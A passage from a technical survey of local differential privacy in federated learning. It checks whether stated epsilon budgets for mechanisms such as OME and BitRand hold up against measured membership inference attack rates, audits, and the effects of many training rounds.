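A second problem is that the lower bound for BitRand is close to 0. Nguyen and colleagues note that an embedding written as *b* bits has 2^b possible values, so the bound is approximately 1 − P. With so many values, *P* is also very close to 1. For any mechanism with a total budget of ε, the average probability that a value survives unchanged is at most e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1). Averaged over all possible values, the theorem therefore can't guarantee more than the k-ary formula.

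At ε = 8 with a batch of 64, a 95% success rate is guaranteed only if there are at most about 260 possible values, far too few to represent embeddings of 512 numbers. Yet Nguyen and colleagues report that their simulated lower bound matches a measured success rate of about 100% at ε = 8. Either their calculation used a wider ball than the theorem does, or the stated ε didn't cover the whole embedding.

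On text, the measured rates are below the ceiling at small ε. The fully connected attack on BERT scored 0.86 under k-ary randomised response at ε = 4, where the ceiling is 0.982, and 0.59 at ε = 2, where it is 0.881. Part of this gap may arise because the attack checks only whether one gradient is zero, so these scores don't prove that a budget of 2 to 4 would stop a better attack.

The lower bound on attack success can show a client only that a budget is unsafe, not that it is safe. A client that reports one of 1,024 values at ε = 10 in a batch of 64 knows that an attack needing little computation will succeed at least 98% of the time. At ε = 4 the lower bound gives no information, so the client has to rely on an upper limit. For the same mechanism, that limit is 52.5% for any attacker, provided that the client reports the value only once and sends nothing else about the record.

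## Does a stated epsilon mean the same thing in every experiment?

The meaning of a stated ε depends on which inputs the LDP guarantee compares. It may cover a single bit in one experiment and a whole photo in another. Two studies can therefore both report ε = 1 even though one hides a record almost completely and the other reveals it.

### The unit a budget covers

Published budgets refer to units of very different sizes:

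- One bit. *Leakage-Resilient and Carbon-Neutral Aggregation Featuring the Federated AI-enabled Critical Infrastructure* (2024) proves its budget for two sets of values that differ in exactly one entry, and each entry is a single bit.
- One number, such as a feature of an embedding or a parameter of the model. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Differentially Private Text Representations*, criticise earlier work that stated its budget per parameter, because a model with millions of parameters then has no meaningful guarantee.
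- One patch of an image or one word of a text. The survey *Differentially Private Natural Language Models* (2023) separates methods that protect a word or a token from methods that protect a sentence.
- One record, such as a photo with all its features.
- One client, with all the records it holds.

In the earlier example, a client reduces a photo to the signs of 512 features and randomises each sign with ε = 1. The budget for the whole photo is ε = 512, because two photos can have opposite signs on every feature and the log ratios then add up to as much as 512. Even a typical report, which agrees with the true photo on 374 signs and disagrees on 138, gives odds of e²³⁶ to 1 in favour of the true photo over one with every sign reversed.

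If the budget of 1 covers the whole photo, each sign gets a budget of 1/512 and arrives correct 50.05% of the time. The best attacker can tell the two photos apart 51% of the time. Both clients could report ε = 1.

The same arithmetic works for bits. *Multi-Message Shuffled Privacy in Federated Learning* (2023) gives the budget of a bit that flips with probability *p* below one half:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{bit}} = \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

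*Privacy-Aware Compression for Federated Data Analysis* (2022) protects a value of *b* bits with a total budget of ε by randomising each bit with a budget of ε/b. Anyone who knows a mechanism's flipping probabilities can check its stated ε by calculating each bit's budget, adding up the budgets of the bits that can differ between two records, and comparing the sum with the stated figure.

### A check that needs only the success rate

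Many papers don't report the flipping probabilities, but a reader can also check the stated ε against an attack's success rate *s*. Solving the ceiling formula for ε gives the effective ε, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which is the smallest budget consistent with that rate.

If the effective ε is above the stated one, something is wrong with the accounting. The stated budget may apply to a unit smaller than a record, the proof or code may contain an error, or the experiment may not match the membership inference game it describes. An effective ε below the stated one is not reassuring, because the attack may be weak.

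The attack results for OME (Optimized Multiple Encoding) are higher than a stated ε of 1 allows. In 2023, Nguyen and colleagues tested their trained neuron against both BitRand and OME, which also flips the bits of the embedding. The attack on OME succeeded about 90% of the time on CelebA and CIFAR-10 and more than 95% on ImageNet, and these rates barely changed between ε = 1 and ε = 10. At ε = 1, no attacker can exceed 73%. The measured rates are possible only if ε is at least 2.2 on the first two datasets and 2.9 on ImageNet.

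These minimums ignore the other records in the client's batch, any of which can cause a false alarm. With the batch formula used earlier for BitRand, a server that only checks whether one neuron's gradient is zero needs more:

| Dataset | Batch | Success rate under OME | Effective ε | Effective ε allowing for the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 20 | about 0.90 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | about 0.90 | 2.2 | 6.1 |
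| ImageNet | 64 | over 0.95 | 2.9 | 6.4 |

The last column assumes that the other records are independent draws from the population, as in the game.

### Why OME leaks the same amount at every ε

OME writes each of the embedding's *r* numbers as *l* bits, strings all *rl* bits together and flips them with probabilities that depend on a parameter λ, which Nguyen and colleagues call α. A true 1 and a true 0 become a reported 1 with these probabilities:

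$$\Pr[1\to 1] = \begin{cases}\dfrac{\lambda}{1+\lambda} & \text{even positions}\\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{1+\lambda^{3}} & \text{odd positions}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad \Pr[0\to 1] = \frac{1}{1+\lambda e^{\varepsilon/(rl)}}$$

The budget ε appears only once in the noise formula, divided by the total number of bits. Lyu and colleagues used ten bits per number, or 5,120 bits for an embedding of 512 numbers. At λ = 100, their usual setting, raising ε from 1 to 10 lowers the chance that a 0 becomes a 1 from 0.990% to 0.988%. The noise changes so little that the attack's success rate stays almost the same.

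The amount of noise is the bigger problem. In even positions, each bit keeps its value with 99% probability. In odd positions, the client reports 0 almost every time, whatever the true bit is. So the server receives half of the encoded record with about 1% of its bits wrong, and little information about the other half. If we count positions from zero, as Nguyen and colleagues do, the readable half includes the sign of every number.

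If two embeddings differ in a single even-position bit, a reported 1 is 99% likely under one and 0.99% likely under the other. The likelihood ratio is about 100, which is λ, and its natural logarithm is 4.6, so ε cannot be below 4.6 for this pair, whatever ε is stated. For a single odd-position bit, a reported 1 is rare but about 9,900 times as likely under a true 0 as under a true 1, so ε must be at least 9.2. Over all 5,120 bits, the log ratios can add up to about 35,000.

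Lyu and colleagues claim ε-LDP for any two inputs, not only for neighbouring inputs such as embeddings that differ in one bit, and they divide ε by the number of bits for that reason. The calculation above contradicts the theorem even when the embeddings differ in only one bit.

The error seems to be in how the proof combines the bits. It gives every even position a factor of about λ² and every odd position a factor of about 1/λ². With equally many of each, λ cancels and e^ε remains. But an upper bound needs the largest factor each position can contribute, and 1/λ² is roughly the smallest for an odd position. If two embeddings differ only in even positions, there are no 1/λ² factors to cancel the λ² factors.

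At λ = 1 the stated ε holds: every true 1 becomes a fair coin flip, a true 0 becomes a nearly fair one, and the log ratios over all bits add up to less than ε. But accuracy suffers. On a task with seven possible intents behind a user's query, Lyu and colleagues report that the model scored 13% at λ = 1 and ε = 1, about what guessing would give. At λ = 100 and the same stated ε it scored 91%, compared with 94% without any noise. Lowering ε to 0.5 barely reduced accuracy.

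Lyu and colleagues credit OME's better bit-flipping probabilities for its lead over two older methods, which scored close to guessing on film, shop and restaurant reviews at ε = 1. The calculation suggests a simpler reason, that OME adds much less noise than its stated budget requires. OME wouldn't be the first method to provide less privacy than claimed. According to *Differentially Private Natural Language Models*, Habernal showed in 2021 that ADePT, a method for privatising text, is not differentially private.

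### BitRand's budget, bit by bit

Lai, Phan and colleagues proposed BitRand in 2021 to stop the budget from growing with the size of the embedding. It flips a bit with a probability that depends on the bit's place *j* within its number, where *j* = 0 is the sign. In the appendix to their 2023 study, Nguyen and colleagues give formulas equivalent to

$$\Pr[\text{flip}] = \frac{\alpha e^{j\varepsilon/l}}{1+\alpha e^{j\varepsilon/l}}, \qquad 0 < \alpha \le \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon + rl}{2r\sum_{j=0}^{l-1} e^{2j\varepsilon/l}}}$$

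The budget of one bit is then |ln α + jε/l|. The table gives the sum of these budgets over 512 ten-bit numbers, with α at its maximum, the setting that leaks least overall.

| Stated ε | Chance that a sign bit flips | Budget of one sign bit | Budget of one number | Budget of all 512 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 0.88 | 4.3 | 2,210 |
| 3 | 9.2% | 2.3 | 10.5 | 5,350 |
| 5 | 1.9% | 3.9 | 18 | 9,240 |
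| 10 | 0.03% | 8.3 | 39 | 20,040 |

The stated ε covers a single bit in every row, but it doesn't cover two sign bits, which need an ε of 1.75 when the stated ε is 1 and 4.6 when it is 3. The numbers are consistent if the guarantee is for embeddings that differ in one bit, but not if it is for any two records, which is how Nguyen and colleagues define LDP.

The condition on α is also odd because it sets only a maximum, even though a smaller α means fewer flips. As printed, it would let a client choose an α of one in a billion and send its embedding almost unchanged at any stated ε.

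The totals in the last column are worst cases, since no two real photos differ in every bit, but an attacker needs far less difference than that. If two embeddings differ in only one in every twenty bits, spread evenly over the ten places, the bell-curve approximation for many small budgets implies that the best attacker would tell a lone record of one from the other more than 99.9% of the time at a stated ε of 1.

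The trained neuron did much worse than that. If the budget actually applies to each bit, that would still explain why the neuron's success rate on CIFAR-10 was higher than a budget of 3 to 5 per record allows. It would also mean that the protection seen at ε = 3 comes more from the limits of one attack than from the strength of the guarantee.

These figures are calculated from the published formulas, assuming ten bits per number. A different number of bits would change the totals, but the budgets would still have to be tiny to keep the total for thousands of bits within 1.

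Cao, Li and He argue in *LDP-Slicing* that LDP damages images because people apply it to an unsuitable representation of them. They instead randomise bit-planes, each of which holds the bits of equal rank from all pixels. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 24,576 bits, so a budget of 1 for each bit adds up to a budget of 24,576 for the whole image. A reader of any bit-level method therefore needs to know whether its stated epsilon covers one bit or the whole image.

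### The attention result at ε = 3

The near-100% success rate that Nguyen and colleagues measured for the attention attack in 2025 is also above the ceiling, which is 95.3% at ε = 3. A success rate of 99% would mean an effective ε of at least 4.6.

The explanation may be that ε applies to different units in different parts of the paper. The proof of the ceiling compares two datasets that differ in one entry, here an image, and assumes a budget of ε for that whole entry. According to the analysis of the attention attack, however, LDP mechanisms for such data generally work on one pattern at a time, here a patch. If each patch has a budget of 3, a CIFAR-10 image of 49 patches has a total budget of 147, and an ImageNet image of 144 patches has 432. The ceiling for budgets that large is practically 100%.

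Counting patches may not be enough, though, because the attack looks for a single pattern from the target image. If that pattern had a sound budget of 3, the server could not do better than 95.3% from that pattern alone. The attack did better, so either some evidence came from the image's other patches, or each patch had a budget above 3. The second is plausible because each CIFAR-10 patch consists of 768 numbers, and the stated ε may apply to each number separately. The budget would then be 2,304 for a patch and about 113,000 for the image.

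### Auditing a mechanism

The effective ε is a rough check because it ignores sampling error and uses only the average success rate. Auditing does the same job more carefully. Arcolezi and Gambs built a tool for it, LDP-Auditor, which attacks the mechanism directly, with no federated training involved:

1. Choose two inputs, v₁ and v₂, and run the mechanism many times on each.
2. Let an attack guess the input from each report. Count how often it answers v₁ when the input was v₁, which gives the TPR, and when it was v₂, which gives the FPR.
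3. Allow for chance with Clopper–Pearson intervals, which turn a count into a range for the underlying probability. Take the low end for the TPR and the high end for the FPR.
4. Calculate

$$\varepsilon_{\text{audit}} = \ln\frac{\text{TPR}_{\text{low}} - \delta}{\text{FPR}_{\text{high}}}$$

With the settings used, the result is a lower bound on the true ε at 99% confidence. If this bound exceeds the stated ε, the mechanism breaks its guarantee.

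OME would quickly fail such an audit. Suppose the encodings v₁ and v₂ differ only in one even-position bit, which is 1 in v₁, and the attack guesses v₁ whenever that bit is 1 in the output. In 100 runs on each input, we would expect the attack to guess v₁ correctly about 99 times and wrongly about once. Those counts would be enough to show with 99% confidence that ε is at least 2.5. With a million runs on each input, the audit would give a lower bound of about 4.58, just under the true value of 4.6 for that bit.

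The number of runs limits the largest lower bound on ε that an audit can establish. Even if an attack never errs, 10,000 runs can show only that ε is at least 7.42, and the million runs that Arcolezi and Gambs used can show only that it is at least about 12. Audits with weak attacks also need many runs. For an attack with a 60% success rate, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues needed about 1,500 samples to estimate ε to within 0.15 using Clopper–Pearson intervals, and just over 500 with their own Bayesian method. Collecting that many samples takes a lot of compute in central training, where each one may require training another model, but an LDP mechanism usually runs in a fraction of a second.

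For most mechanisms other than k-ary randomised response, the gap between the stated ε and the estimated ε grew with the number of possible values. The stated ε was up to 2.5 times the estimate at 25 values and up to five times at 200. The classic formula for Gaussian noise gave the lowest estimates, well below those for a newer formula that calculates the required noise exactly. Two clients with the same ε and δ can therefore add different amounts of Gaussian noise if they use different formulas.

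The audits also found an error in the Python package pure-LDP. It affected mechanisms that encode a value as a row of zeros with a single 1 and then randomise each bit. The code first turned some zeros into ones at random, sometimes including the bit for the user's true value. It then set the true bit to 1 with the intended probability but did not reset it to 0 otherwise, so the true bit was 1 too often.

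The published steps for the symmetric version of the mechanism imply a true ε of 1.68 when the user requests 1, and 1.23 for a request of 0.25. At a requested ε of 6, the true value is 6.05, so an audit at large budgets could easily miss the bug. The package's developers fixed it after Arcolezi and Gambs contacted them.

### What a failed attack leaves open

An audit gives only a lower bound on ε, so a low result doesn't prove that ε is small. Arcolezi and Gambs removed the noise from binary local hashing, so that each client sent its true bit along with the random assignment of bits to candidates. This version doesn't satisfy LDP at any finite ε, because if two candidates have different bits, the report rules one of them out. Yet the audit gave a value below 1.

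The reason is the attack, which picks a value at random from all those that match the reported bit. With 100 possible values, about 50 match, so the attack names v₁ in about 2% of runs when v₁ is the input. When v₂ is the input, v₁ matches only half of the time, and the attack names it in about 1% of runs. The ratio is 2, which gives an estimated ε of ln 2, or about 0.69. An attack that checked whether v₁ matches the reported bit would rule out v₁ in about half of the runs when v₂ is the input and never when v₁ is the input, which would show that ε has no finite value.

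Arcolezi and Gambs suggest that random hashing gives some privacy that the worst-case definition ignores. That may be true against an attacker trying to learn a client's value from a long list, but hashing helps much less against membership inference, where the server already has a target record and only has to check whether it fits.

A second case from the same paper concerns records with several attributes. In the method called RS+FD, the client picks one of its *d* attributes at random, randomises it with a larger budget ε′, and fills in the others with random fake values. The server doesn't know which attribute is real, so the method claims a smaller budget for the whole record, with

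$$\varepsilon' = \ln\big(d\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+1\big)$$

For ten attributes and a stated ε of 1, ε′ is 2.9. The stated ε is correct for two records that differ in one attribute, but not for two that differ in all ten. If every reported value matches the first record and none matches the second, the real value matches the first record whichever attribute it came from. The odds in favor of the first record are then e^ε′ to 1, so the budget for the whole record is 2.9.

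The audit of RS+FD compared records that differ in every attribute, which are the right inputs for finding this problem. But its attack guesses which attribute is real and uses only that one. The likelihood ratio for one attribute never exceeds e^ε, so no number of runs could have exposed the problem, whereas an attack that used all ten attributes could have.

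## How much does epsilon matter against attackers who only observe?

A server that doesn't tamper with the model can use only the traces of ordinary training, mainly that a model fits its training records better than new ones. These traces are often faint, and noise easily hides them. In several experiments, passive attacks fell to about chance level at epsilon values in the tens or even the thousands, where the LDP guarantee rules out almost nothing.

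### What a passive attacker measures

Most passive attacks use one or more of four signals:

- The loss is the number that training reduces, and it measures how wrong the model's answer is. Members usually have a lower loss, so the attacker answers "member" when the loss is below a threshold.
- The confidence is the probability that the model gives to each possible answer. Models tend to be surer about members, and an attacker can see this just by querying the model.
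- The gradient for the target record measures how strongly the record would still pull on the parameters. Training pushes this pull towards zero for members.
- The change over rounds shows when the model learns a record. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *United We Defend*, found that the gap in average loss between members and non-members widened markedly after 60 of 100 rounds.

All four signals come from overfitting, the tendency of a model to do better on its training data than on new data. For one very simple attack, the advantage equals the gap between the model's accuracy on training records and its accuracy on new ones. The attack labels a record a member whenever the model classifies it correctly, so its TPR is the accuracy on training records and its FPR is the accuracy on new records. If the model is right on 99% of training records and 75% of new ones, the advantage is 0.24 and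 the success rate is 0.62. If the accuracies are 70% and 69%, the success rate is 0.505.

A model can generalise well and still leak through its gradients. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, attacked a publicly available image classifier that was 82% accurate on new CIFAR-100 images. An attacker who saw only the model's outputs correctly judged whether an image was in the training set 54.5% of the time, and one who also used the gradients did so 74.3% of the time. Nasr and colleagues explain that the gradient has millions of numbers, far more than there are training records, so it can't behave the same way on members and non-members.

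In federated learning, their passive server reached 79.2% on the same kind of model, and a participant who saw only the combined updates reached 72.2%. The server gains from seeing each client's updates separately, and both attackers gain from seeing many updates computed on the same data. Two active versions of the server's attack reached 82.1% and 87.3%, so without noise, observing worked almost as well as interfering. Later work uses these results as the baseline for training without protection.

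### Noise on the records or noise in training

Noise can weaken a passive attack by masking the record, so that the model or the server never receives the true version, or by keeping the model from fitting any single record closely. Bernau, Robl and colleagues show both effects in *Comparing local and central differential privacy using membership inference attacks*, although their training was not federated.

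The experiments used patients' hospital stays in Texas, shopping records, photos of faces and an artificial variant of the shopping data. For local noise, they applied randomised response to every yes/no feature of a record, or Laplace noise to every pixel, before training. For central noise, they trained on the true records with DP-SGD, which caps the size of each record's gradient and adds Gaussian noise to every training step. The attacker saw all the finished model's parameters, already knew the membership of half the records, and used the gradient attack of Nasr and colleagues.

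Bernau and colleagues measured the attack by its average precision, the share of "member" answers that are right, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Members and non-members were equally common, so random guessing scores 0.5. The table shows results for the hospital data, where the model chose among 300 medical procedures.

| Noise | ε for the whole record | Model's accuracy on its training data | Average precision of the attack |
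|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Local, 3 per feature | about 19,000 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Local, 1 per feature | about 6,400 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Central | 260 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Central | 7.4 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Central | 2.1 | 0.22 | 0.51 |

With a local epsilon of 3 per feature, the model fitted its training data perfectly, but the attack was close to guessing. At that budget, randomised response flips about 300 of a record's 6,382 features. This masks the true record, because the model memorised the noisy copy and its loss on the original revealed little. As central noise increased, the model instead fitted fewer of its training records, and the attack weakened as the fit worsened.

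### A local ε in the thousands and a central ε below 1

The table below compares local and central budgets at which the attack did equally well on the shopping data, which has 600 products per record and 50 customer groups to predict. The local budgets are very large because they add up over all the features, while the central budgets are small.

| Average precision of the attack | Central ε | Local ε per product | Local ε for the whole record |
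|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 88 | 2 | 1,200 |
| 0.54 | 1.8 | 1 | 600 |
| 0.53 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 300 |

Bernau and colleagues also compared the budgets at which local and central noise reduced the attack to chance. On the hospital data, the local ε was 6,382 and the central ε was between 0.3 and 0.9. On the shopping data they were 60 and 0.3 to 0.4, and on the face data 6,250 and 1.5 to 2.1. The local figure for faces is uncertain, since the smallest setting in the plots, 1 per pixel, would give a total of 62,500. The ratios of local to central ε also depend on what counts as chance. In the hospital table, the attack's average precision is 0.51 at a central ε of 2.1, which is seven times the 0.3 in the comparison.

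When the attack worked about equally well against models with local and central noise, the models were also often about equally accurate, and neither kind of noise was better on every dataset. Bernau and colleagues conclude that data scientists shouldn't rule out local noise just because its ε is large. The comparison supports this only for the attack they tested, in which the attacker sees just the finished model.

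The two guarantees are not equally strong. A central ε of 0.3 limits any attacker who sees the finished model to a 57% success rate, even one using a method not yet invented. A local ε of 6,382 is too large to give a meaningful limit, so the evidence that local noise protects the model comes only from tests against existing attacks.

The experiment also leaves out the untrusted party who receives something closer to the record, which is the reason local noise is needed. If two shopping records differ in 20 of the 600 products, someone who sees one of them after randomised response at ε = 1 per product can tell which it was more than 98% of the time. At the same budget, an attacker who saw only the model trained on 8,000 such records did little better than guessing on the shopping data. A federated server that receives noisy records, or gradients from small batches of them, has a much easier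 task than that attacker.

*Assessing Differentially Private Deep Learning with Membership Inference* (Bernau, Grassal and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, used an attack that relied only on the model's outputs. It also found similar protection at very different budgets. With ten customer groups, the attack's precision was the same at a local ε of 60 and a central ε of 1.1. But on most datasets, the tradeoff between accuracy and protection was quite different for local and central noise, whereas the published version found similar tradeoffs. The measured equivalence therefore depends partly on the attack and on how one scores it. In the published version, access to gradients and losses added only 3–5% to the average precision.

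No record-level ε can prevent an attacker from telling training records from test records when the two come from different distributions, as they did in the artificial shopping data. With ten groups, the attack's average precision on these data was still 0.97 at a central ε of 0.4. That budget allows a precision of about 0.60 when training and test records differ only in membership, so the attack must have recognised the kind of data, as in the hospital experiments by Humphries and colleagues.

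### Local noise on the gradients

In federated learning, a client can add noise locally by running DP-SGD on its own records. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020) tested this in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, with four clients and the attack of Nasr and colleagues. The table gives the passive server's success rate and the model's task accuracy, without noise and with noise at a local ε of 8.6.

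| Data | Attack, no noise | Attack, ε = 8.6 | Accuracy, no noise | Accuracy, ε = 8.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images | 84% | 58% | 82% | 68% |
| Shopping records | 71% | 51% | 84% | 65% |
| Hospital stays | 65% | 55% | 56% | 48% |

The upper bound on attack success at ε = 8.6 is above 99.9%, so the measured protection is far better than the guarantee. The protection also reduced accuracy by 8 to 19 percentage points. A success rate of 58% is consistent with an effective ε of only 0.32, which reflects the weakness of the attack more than the strength of the mechanism.

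Capping the size of the updates gave almost no protection without substantial noise. A participant passively attacking the CIFAR-100 model was right 73% of the time with no defence, 72% with a cap, and 70% with a cap and a little noise. At a local ε of 8.6, the attack's accuracy fell to 52%.

Naseri and colleagues also tested a central ε of 5.8 that covers everything a participant holds. On the images, the passive participant was right 58% of the time with central noise and 52% with local noise. On the shopping records, it was right 53% of the time with central noise and 58% with local noise, so neither budget was consistently safer. The researchers did not test the server as an attacker in the central case, because a server that adds the noise sees the updates before adding it.

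### Genomic records at ε = 200 and ε = 10

In 2025 NIST ran an exercise in which outside teams attacked federated models of soybean genetics. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes the entry that scored highest on the unprotected and weakly protected models. Four clients trained models to predict soybean seed coat colour from 125,767 gene variants. In the protected models, the clients added the noise themselves through DP-SGD, so the differential privacy was local.

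The attacker was the server, which could query each client's model but did not look at gradients or parameters. One client colluded with it and revealed its own members. For each of 73 records, the attacker had to name the client that had trained on it, or answer that none had. Random assignment gets about 26% right, so a score of 53% is about twice as good as chance, though in the usual membership inference game it would be barely better than chance.

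The attack combined the outputs of seven simpler attacks with the model's loss on the record. It placed 39 of the 73 records correctly (53.4%) without noise, 28 (38.4%) at ε = 200 and 18 (24.7%) at ε = 10. With only 73 records, each one changes the score by 1.4 points, so the attack's lead over the next-best entry at ε = 200 could be chance. At ε = 10, all the entries scored near or below random assignment.

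The models had trained for 100 passes over at most a few hundred records each, which encourages overfitting and helps the attacker. Using a more ordinary federated schedule of 50 rounds, de Carvalho Bertoli found an accuracy of about 93% without noise and 80–85% at ε = 200. At ε = 10 accuracy was between 16% and 47%, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four colours, so the model may well have learned too little to leak anything.

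### Local noise on whole updates

A client can also train normally and add noise once, to the complete update. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models* (Xue, Tu and colleagues, 2026) did this for a counselling chatbot. Each client trained a small adapter, a set of extra parameters attached to a frozen language model. It then capped its update at a length of 1, added Gaussian noise and sent the result to the server. The stated ε applies to one round, although training lasted 100.

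In the privacy test, two clients trained on synthetic counselling sessions, and attackers tried to distinguish these sessions from ones no client had used. The table gives the AUC of three attacks, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. One attack uses the loss, another the least likely words in the text, and the third the text's compressed length.

| ε per round | Loss | Least likely words | Compression |
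|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.567 |
| 3 | 0.719 | 0.686 | 0.565 |
| 5 | 0.725 | 0.697 | 0.568 |
| 7 | 0.725 | 0.693 | 0.567 |
| No noise | 0.737 | 0.692 | 0.571 |

None of the budgets Xue and colleagues tested seems to have protected the sessions much. They conclude that ε = 3 protects best and that lowering it to 1 brings no consistent gain. Their figures do rank in that order, but the differences are tiny. Moving from no noise to ε = 3 lowered the loss attack's AUC by 0.019, and the attack on unlikely words did slightly better at ε = 1, 5 and 7 than without noise. The test compared 200 member sessions with 200 others. If each session counts once, chance alone moves an AUC by about 0.025, although testing every model on the same sessions makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

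The experiment probably added much less noise than the paper's formula requires. At ε = 1, the formula gives a standard deviation of 4.8 for every parameter. In an adapter with a million parameters, the noise would have a total length of about 4,800, while the update it hides has a length of at most 1. That much noise should have ruined the chatbot, yet the model scored highest among nine in an automatic evaluation of counselling skill. Less noise would also explain why the noise barely affected the attacks.

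The formula also assumes that two clients' updates differ by at most 1. Two updates of length 1 that point in opposite directions differ by 2, so the noise should be twice as large for the guarantee to hide which of any two updates the client computed.

### Central noise and a published model

FedPower, a method for fine-tuning language models, adds noise centrally. *Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization* (Tran, Milanova and Patterson, 2026) assumes that an honest server combines the updates of six clients and adds the noise before anyone else sees the model. The attackers are outsiders who get only the final model.

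The first of three attacks trains imitation models on similar data to learn how outputs differ between members and non-members. The second compares a record's loss with a threshold, and the third compares it with the loss of imitation models that haven't trained on that record. Without noise, the best attack was right 61% of the time. At ε = 9, 6 and 3, all three were right about half the time. The loss attack's curve of true against false positives was still slightly above chance at ε = 9, but not at 6 or 3.

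Average accuracy over the test tasks fell only from 87.1% at ε = 9 to 85.2% at ε = 3. The result does not cover an attack by the server itself.

### Two reasons for a plateau

Lowering ε further had no visible effect on the attacks in either language-model study, but this indicates good protection only for FedPower, where the attacks had already reached chance at ε = 9. In the counselling study, the AUC stayed near 0.72 at every budget, far above the 0.5 expected by chance, because the noise hardly changed the model.

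Lowering ε from 9 to 3 still reduces the upper bound on any attacker's success, but the measurements don't show the difference because the attacks tested were already no better than chance at ε = 9.

Bernau and colleagues measure what a client pays for each step with the ratio

$$\varphi = \frac{\text{share of the attack's lead over guessing that the noise removes}}{\text{share of the model's lead over guessing that the noise removes}}$$

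A φ above 1 means that the noise hurts the attack more than the model. On the hospital data, the attack loses 96% of its advantage over guessing when its average precision falls from 0.77 to 0.51. If the model loses half of its own advantage, φ is about 1.9. Once the attack does no better than guessing, the numerator of φ can't grow, so extra noise only lowers φ. In the experiments, φ was favourable only within a limited range of ε, which differed between datasets.

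### Why active attacks survive more noise

Nguyen and colleagues' trained neuron was about 99% accurate at a stated ε of 9, while the passive server in Naseri and colleagues' experiments was at most 58% accurate at an ε of 8.6. Part of the gap arises because the two budgets cover different units. The rest comes from differences in what obscures the membership signal.

Suppose a client caps the gradients of 64 records at length 1 and averages them. The target shifts the average by up to 1/64, or about 0.016, along the direction of its own gradient. If the other 63 records' individual contributions along that direction have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average varies by about 0.037 from batch to batch, more than twice the target's contribution. A passive server that looks only along this direction correctly guesses whether the target was in the batch about 58% of the time, even if the client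 adds no noise.

An active server can set up a neuron that the other records don't activate, so they contribute nothing to its gradient and only the client's noise hides the target. If that noise has a standard deviation of 0.005, the active server is right 94% of the time, while the passive server stays at 58%, even though the client's gradient has the same ε in both cases. Passive servers can improve on this by combining many directions and many rounds, but they can't control how much the other records contribute.

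Interfering with training doesn't by itself make an attack succeed, though. The strongest active attack that Naseri and colleagues tried isolates one client from the others, raises the model's loss on the target record, and then checks whether training lowers it again. The attack still depends on how well the model fits that record, and local noise cut its success on CIFAR-100 from 91% to 53%.

### Records that an average hides

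In an experiment by Bai and colleagues, an attack was close to chance on average but still exposed some records. Ten clients trained on CIFAR-100, and two of them used DP-SGD. Against those two, an attack that follows a record's loss over the rounds had an AUC of 0.54, down from 0.65 without any defence. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 15.6% of members, up from 10.5%. By the limit on low false positive rates, identifying 15.6% is possible only if ε is at least 5. An AUC of 0.54 is possible at ε = 0.16, since the highest AUC that ε allows equals the ceiling on the success rate.

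Adding noise can make a client's records easier to identify. Bai and colleagues point out that the non-members in federated learning include other clients' records. If those clients train without noise, the shared model fits their records more closely than the defended client's, and the attacker can use that difference to tell them apart.

The choice of attack matters as much. When all ten clients used DP-SGD, one attack had an AUC of 0.53 and another that tracks several signals across rounds had 0.98. Anyone who ran only the first attack would have concluded that the noise worked. An AUC of 0.98 implies an ε of at least 3.9 if members and non-members came from the same population.

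The genomic data have the same problem, with far fewer records. de Carvalho Bertoli tested two attacks on the colluding client, whose 116 records all had known membership. At ε = 200 and a false positive rate of at most 1%, an attack that used only the loss found none of the 13 members, and the combined attack found four. At ε = 10, both found none. Each member changes the true positive rate by almost eight points, and with 103 non-members the test can't measure a false positive rate below about 1%. It would take a much larger test to detect an attack that correctly identifies one record in a thousand and makes no guess about the rest.

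## What happens to the guarantee over many training rounds?

A client may reply to the server in hundreds of rounds, and the server can keep every reply. How much more the server can learn from the accumulated replies depends on whether the client draws its noise once or draws new noise each round.

### One noisy copy or fresh noise

If the client in the 2023 study by Nguyen and colleagues randomised its records once, stored the results and trained on them in every round, the whole run would satisfy the ε of that single randomisation. This would hold whatever models the server sent, because post-processing does not weaken the guarantee. *Operator-Theoretic Framework for Gradient-Free Federated Learning* (2025) uses this argument to avoid round-by-round accounting. Its clients add noise to their data once and train without repeated communication, but the argument would cover any number of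 rounds.

Reusing the copy reduces accuracy, because it contains the same errors in every round and further training can't average them out. The client also has to keep the copy, because losing it and randomising the records again would use the privacy budget a second time.

When the client draws fresh noise each round, these errors average out over time, both in the model and in the attack. On ImageNet at ε of 3 to 4, the attack with the trained neuron was right in at least 58% of single-round games. If its errors were independent between rounds, a server could repeat a 58% attack 100 times, take the majority answer, and be right about 95% of the time. If the client instead reused a stored noisy copy, the attack would give the same answer all 100 times.

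A client can safely reuse a noisy gradient. But if it adds the same noise to two different gradients, for example because its random number generator restarts from the same seed, the server can subtract one message from the other to get the exact difference between the gradients.

### Adding up the budgets

When each round uses fresh noise, the budgets add up, as they do for any repeated release. *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) states this as a theorem, in which the δ values also add up. At 0.5 per round, 100 rounds use a total budget of 50. A budget of 0.5 limits an attacker to a 62% success rate, but a budget of 50 sets practically no limit. For this reason, *Beyond Weights and Gradients* (2026) calls a single-round guarantee insufficient for continuous federated learning.

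A client can stay within a chosen total epsilon by dividing it equally among the rounds, one of the strategies in *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026). A total of 0.5 over 100 rounds leaves 0.005 for each.

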